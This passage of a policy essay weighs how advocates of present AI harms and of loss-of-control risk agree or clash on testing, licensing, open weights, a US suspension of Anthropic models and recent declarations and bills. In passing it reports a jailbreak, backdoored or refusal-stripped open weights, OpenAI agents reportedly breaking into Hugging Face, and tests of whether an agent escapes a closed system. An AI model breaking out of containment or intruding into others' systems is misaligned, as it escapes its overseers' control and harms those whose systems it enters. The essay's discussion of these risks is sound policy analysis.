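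That position would be awkward, though, because she would have to believe that AI will become capable enough to replace an army and a civil service, and obedient enough never to act against its owners. The more a critic fears what obedient AI could do for its owners, the more she needs evidence that it would obey them. After the incidents at OpenAI in 2026, owners who gave similar systems control of weapons would be taking a considerable risk themselves.

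Accepting these arguments also requires safety researchers to stop treating all work on surveillance, lost jobs or corporate power as separate from preventing catastrophe, a division that Hinton's contrast with Gebru suggested. But Kasirzadeh grants that not every social risk has existential implications. A person rejected for a job by biased software has been wronged, whether or not the rejection makes civilization more likely to collapse.

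## Which policies the two positions share and where they conflict

Present-harm critics and people who put loss of control first now share some fears, such as a few companies gaining lasting power over everyone else. They also support some of the same policies, though fewer than one might expect. The table gives the usual reasons on each side for or against nine measures. ("Divided" means that people on that side disagree or see good reasons both ways.)

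| Measure | Putting present harms first | Putting loss of control first |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | For: finds bias and errors before they hurt people | For: finds deception and dangerous abilities before release |
| Liability | For: compensates victims | For, but no company could pay for a global catastrophe |
| Antitrust | For: reduces dependence on a few firms | Divided: weakens the giants but may add rivals to the race |
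| Public computing capacity | Divided: frees researchers from big firms but may enrich their suppliers | Divided: supports safety research but may speed up the race |
| Worker protections | For: protect pay, privacy and the right to appeal to a person | Mostly for: keep people involved in decisions, but can't contain a model |
| Data-center limits | Mostly for: protect local bills and water supplies | Divided: slow the growth of computing but may move it abroad |
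| Open weights | Divided: less dependence but more misuse | Mostly against, for the most capable models: nobody can recall them |
| Licensing | Divided: public control, but a barrier that protects incumbents | Mostly for: lets a regulator stop an unsafe model |
| Verified slowdown | Divided: slows job losses but leaves the same owners in charge | For: buys time to learn how to control AI |

Both sides support outside testing, but they want testers to look for different things. Testers need thousands of applications and the applicants' ages to find out whether a hiring model rejects older people, while they need security experts and an isolated copy of an agent to find out whether it would break out of a closed system. An agency with 60 testers can't assign all of them to both jobs. The two sides could therefore pass a testing law together and then argue again about which harms should come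 first when the agency writes its budget.

Worker protections are less contentious. Senator Markey's office describes a 63-year-old delivery driver whose company tracked his every move, fired him by automated email in 2021, and answered his appeal with more automated emails. Markey's No Robot Bosses Act would stop employers from relying mainly on such systems for decisions about workers. Anyone who fears gradual disempowerment has a reason to support the bill, because it keeps a person involved in those decisions. In a letter to Congress posted by the Economic Policy Institute, unions and Data & Society joined Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, two groups that also campaign on AI safety, in asking for federal worker protections that states could exceed.

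### Licensing and open weights

The two positions conflict most sharply over who should hold the most capable models. Under a licensing system, a company would need government permission to train or release one. A regulator could station inspectors at five licensed laboratories but not at five thousand, and it could revoke the license of a laboratory that hid a dangerous result.

However, licensing would also protect the licensed companies from competitors. If safety reviews cost $50 million a year, they would add little to the expenses of a company that spends $10 billion a quarter on computing, but they would take half the budget of a laboratory with $100 million in total. An essay from AEI, a free-market research institute, warns that licensing can become "a competitive moat that protects incumbents". Left-wing critics of corporate power have the same worry, although few share AEI's general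 view of regulation.

Releasing a model's weights gives more people access to it, but nobody can undo the release. A company that hosts its own model can fix a flaw for every user at once. If 10,000 people have downloaded the weights and 99 percent of them install the corrected version, 100 flawed copies remain in use, and anyone who wanted the flaw will probably have kept one.

Scott (2026), writing for the left-wing site Truthout, makes a similar point, although he is mainly a critic of corporate power. He notes that people can remove a model's refusals or add hidden backdoors and then share the altered model. He calls this a loss-of-control problem, but he means that nobody controls all the copies. A criminal who misuses one copy may still fully control it. If a future model did act against people's interests, though, thousands of copies in private hands would make it much harder to stop.

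Scott also doubts that open weights spread much power as long as a few companies dominate chips and cloud computing, though that dominance matters less to users who can run a small model on their own machines.

Companies' positions partly reflect what they sell. Twenty-five companies and organizations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published a letter in favor of open weights on July 24, 2026, and more than 270 had signed by August 3. Nvidia sells chips to people who run either open or closed models. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, did not sign. According to Willison (2026), it published its own position, in which it warned of cyberattacks and biological attacks but denied ever having advocated a ban on open weights.

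Governments have broken up monopolies, but nobody can recall every copy of a model once its weights are released. This is a good reason to be more careful about releasing the most dangerous models than about licensing too few companies. But the argument applies only to models that could do great damage, and incumbents can use years of protected profits to lobby against a later breakup. Licensing in America would also do little by itself to limit Chinese open-weight models, which are only a few months behind. That lead might be long enough to repair vulnerable software, but not to solve the problem of control.

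Public computing capacity might ease the conflict. University researchers could study a large model on government machines without renting from Amazon and without anyone releasing the weights. But the government would still have to buy chips, and Scott regards such spending as a familiar way to build markets for private technology.

### How Washington withdrew two models

In June 2026, the US government showed how much power it has over frontier AI companies. President Trump's June 2 executive order set up a voluntary framework for frontier models and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from accessing Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos was especially good at finding security flaws, and the Brennan Center (2026) explains that Fable was the version open to the public.

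Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to comply with the order. It believed that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. After reviewing a demonstration, it said that the technique exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, and the government's letter gave no details that outsiders could use to check its account.

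On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a small group of trusted American companies and agencies, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the government's request. Commerce lifted the controls on Anthropic on June 30, and Fable returned on July 1. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to work with officials on how it releases current and future models, and that Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions. Officials cleared GPT-5.6 for wide release on July 8. In early August, the administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework but declined to publish it.

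The episode counts against the idea that AI companies have grown too powerful for governments to control. Anthropic's founders hold a majority of the votes on most matters, yet officials took the company's best products off the market in an evening. But the order covered only access to two finished models. It didn't prevent Anthropic from training another one, as a government would need to do if it feared losing control of a system inside a laboratory.

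It also gave the president power that Congress had never clearly granted. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* accepts that the order against Anthropic may have been legitimate but points out that under secret rules an administration could give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model and deny it to the Democrats. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that officials were continuing their feud with Anthropic over military uses of Claude and called the result the worst version of a licensing regime.

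The two positions can agree on a remedy for arbitrary use of this power. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive restrict a dangerous model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic's statement also supported a power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Such a law would help both critics who fear abuse of state power and safety advocates who want restrictions to survive a change of president, but it would not settle how many companies should have licenses.

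Meanwhile, restricting the models may have made open weights more popular. Fortune (2026) reported that potential customers, especially in Europe, had decided they needed alternatives to American frontier models, and that many more American businesses were discussing open-source models. A government that restricts closed models unpredictably can therefore push users toward open models, which it cannot withdraw.

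### *Pacing the Frontier*

On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask any company to slow down yet.

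An early version had 1,171 signatures, and Willison later counted 1,324. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) names among the signatories Dario Amodei; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist; and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Laura Weidinger, known for research on the ethical and social harms of language models, also signed, and in her comment she objected to a "mindless race" without assurances that the technology would serve the public interest.

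Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* explains why the signers wanted government help. In a simple example, two laboratories each get a payoff of 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Whatever one laboratory does, the other gets more by racing (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 0), so both race and get 2.

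A fine can change this if laboratories expect to pay more than 2 for racing. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the fine has to be more than 4, because a laboratory that races expects to pay it only half the time. Better inspection would allow smaller fines, which is one reason the signers asked for technical tools as well as an agreement. Whoever ran the inspections and set the fines would also have considerable power over the industry.

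Scott focuses on that power. He accepts that many signers are sincere and that coordinated restraint may be necessary, so he doesn't hold the dismissal version of the priority conclusion. But he asks who would decide when to slow down, what would trigger the decision, and how governments would keep the largest laboratories from writing rules that smaller competitors couldn't afford to follow. His suspicion has some basis, since Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language.

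He also treats the proposal as a labor issue. It would require people to test models and review their output, some of them poorly paid data workers, yet the signers asked for no labor standards or bargaining rights for them. He concedes that a slowdown might delay job losses, but says it would leave ownership and working conditions as they are. Labor standards and bargaining rights are reasonable demands to add to any agreement, but their absence is not a reason to reject one. His further claim, that debate about loss of control can obscure present harms, repeats the distraction argument without new evidence.

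The AI Now Institute does not seem to have published a reply to *Pacing the Frontier*. In 2023, its managing director, Sarah Myers West, told a reporter that the Future of Life Institute's pause letter "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now", and AI Now posted the comment on its site. That objection applies less well to *Pacing the Frontier*, whose signers asked for government involvement and worried about something their own companies were already doing.

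In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz supports the statement because he thinks governments and companies need to prepare early. Otherwise, he argues, they will either be unable to coordinate or have to use much worse methods. The June export controls are a fair example of a worse method, since officials imposed them hurriedly on one company.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

Critics of corporate power have joined safety advocates on at least one broad text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published in March 2026. Bracy says participants wrote it over two days at a Future of Life Institute conference in New Orleans, and that she had never met 97 percent of the people in the room. They included religious leaders, right-wing influencers and parents whose children had died or been hurt after using chatbots.

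Some of the declaration's 33 principles come from the safety side, including a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and the public strongly supports it. Others would prohibit AI monopolies and government bailouts, make developers liable for defects, and require democratic support for decisions about how AI changes work. In its announcement, the Future of Life Institute warned in the same sentence about lost jobs and power in the hands of "a handful of billionaires and their machines".

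Unions for actors and teachers endorsed it, as did Public Citizen, PauseAI and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Individual signers included Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon and Ralph Nader. Daron Acemoglu also signed, although he has long doubted that AI will raise productivity much. He has since told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, that AI will probably displace 10 percent of jobs within a decade.

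The most surprising signatory of the declaration is Meredith Whittaker, who had called existential risk from AI a ghost story. She may have changed her mind, but she could also want to ban superintelligence because it would give its owners too much power, or support the declaration for its other principles.

In May 2026, the list of organizations did not include AI Now, Data & Society, the Distributed AI Research Institute (where Alex Hanna works) or the leading AI companies. Their absence does not prove that they refused, because the organizers may not have asked everyone, and some groups rarely endorse other people's texts.

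The declaration leaves the conflict over licensing mostly unresolved. It calls for independent review before anyone develops highly autonomous systems that may be hard to control, and for avoiding monopolies. It doesn't specify what should happen if only the largest companies can afford the review, and it doesn't mention open weights. The Project Liberty Institute endorsed the text but noted that its provisions on liability and competition would need more detail. Even so, the signers committed to specific rules that each side had reasons to want, which is better evidence of agreement than a joint complaint would be.

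A poll of 1,004 likely voters, published on the declaration's website, found that 72 percent wanted AI companies to be legally responsible for harms and 69 percent wanted superintelligence prohibited until developers could prove it safe. The figures warrant some caution because the declaration's supporters published them. Still, they offer little support for critics who expect a democratic process to put present harms first, since most respondents apparently wanted action on both present harms and superintelligence.

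### Shared opponents in Congress

The campaign against the Great American AI Act is weaker evidence of agreement, because its opponents objected for different reasons. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a plan to override state AI laws for three years. Representative Ted Lieu said that civil rights, labor and AI safety groups had all strongly opposed it, according to Beecher Local's *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception* (2026). Public Citizen objected that states would lose the power to address harm to consumers, whereas a safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

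Public Citizen and the safety group agree that states should be free to act, but they want states to use that freedom for different things. Congress could satisfy Public Citizen by leaving state laws alone, but the safety group would still want stronger rules for frontier models. Congress could also add those rules while overriding state laws on hiring. AI Now and other organizations signed a letter, posted by Check My Ads, asking for strong federal protections that states could build on.

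AI Now has recently concentrated on data centers. In *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (November 13, 2026), it opposed a major energy bill as a "backdoor bailout" of the AI industry. It objected that the bill would override the few powers that local, state and Tribal authorities have over big technology companies, and would speed up data-center construction in return for token protections for electricity customers. It cited the November election results in urging Congress to side with local communities.

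Congress has approved a bill that speeds up permits for power lines, pipelines and solar farms and narrows environmental reviews. The Senate had passed it 62 to 33 by November 19. According to Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, the House approved it 249 to 176 on December 1, and President Trump had pledged to sign it. Most environmental groups opposed the bill, but Blum reports that labor union groups praised it, so even people concerned with present harms disagreed about it.

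The bill's protections could be more than token for other customers, but they are unlikely to slow the industry much. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) reports an estimate from the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the bill's sponsors, that data centers could pay about $55 billion toward transmission costs over ten years, $35 billion more than under current policy. The additional $35 billion is only about 4 percent of the $900 billion that Anthropic alone has committed to computing and infrastructure.

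People who put loss of control first also have a reason to oppose faster construction, because a shortage of electricity is the main obstacle to new AI data centers. But they would not necessarily want the same amendments as AI Now. If data centers had to pay all their own costs and towns could veto them, two of AI Now's three objections would largely disappear, but any center that a town approved could still train a dangerous model. If companies instead agreed to a verified slowdown in training but kept building data centers to sell the models they already had, safety advocates might be satisfied, but the people living next to the data centers would be no better off.
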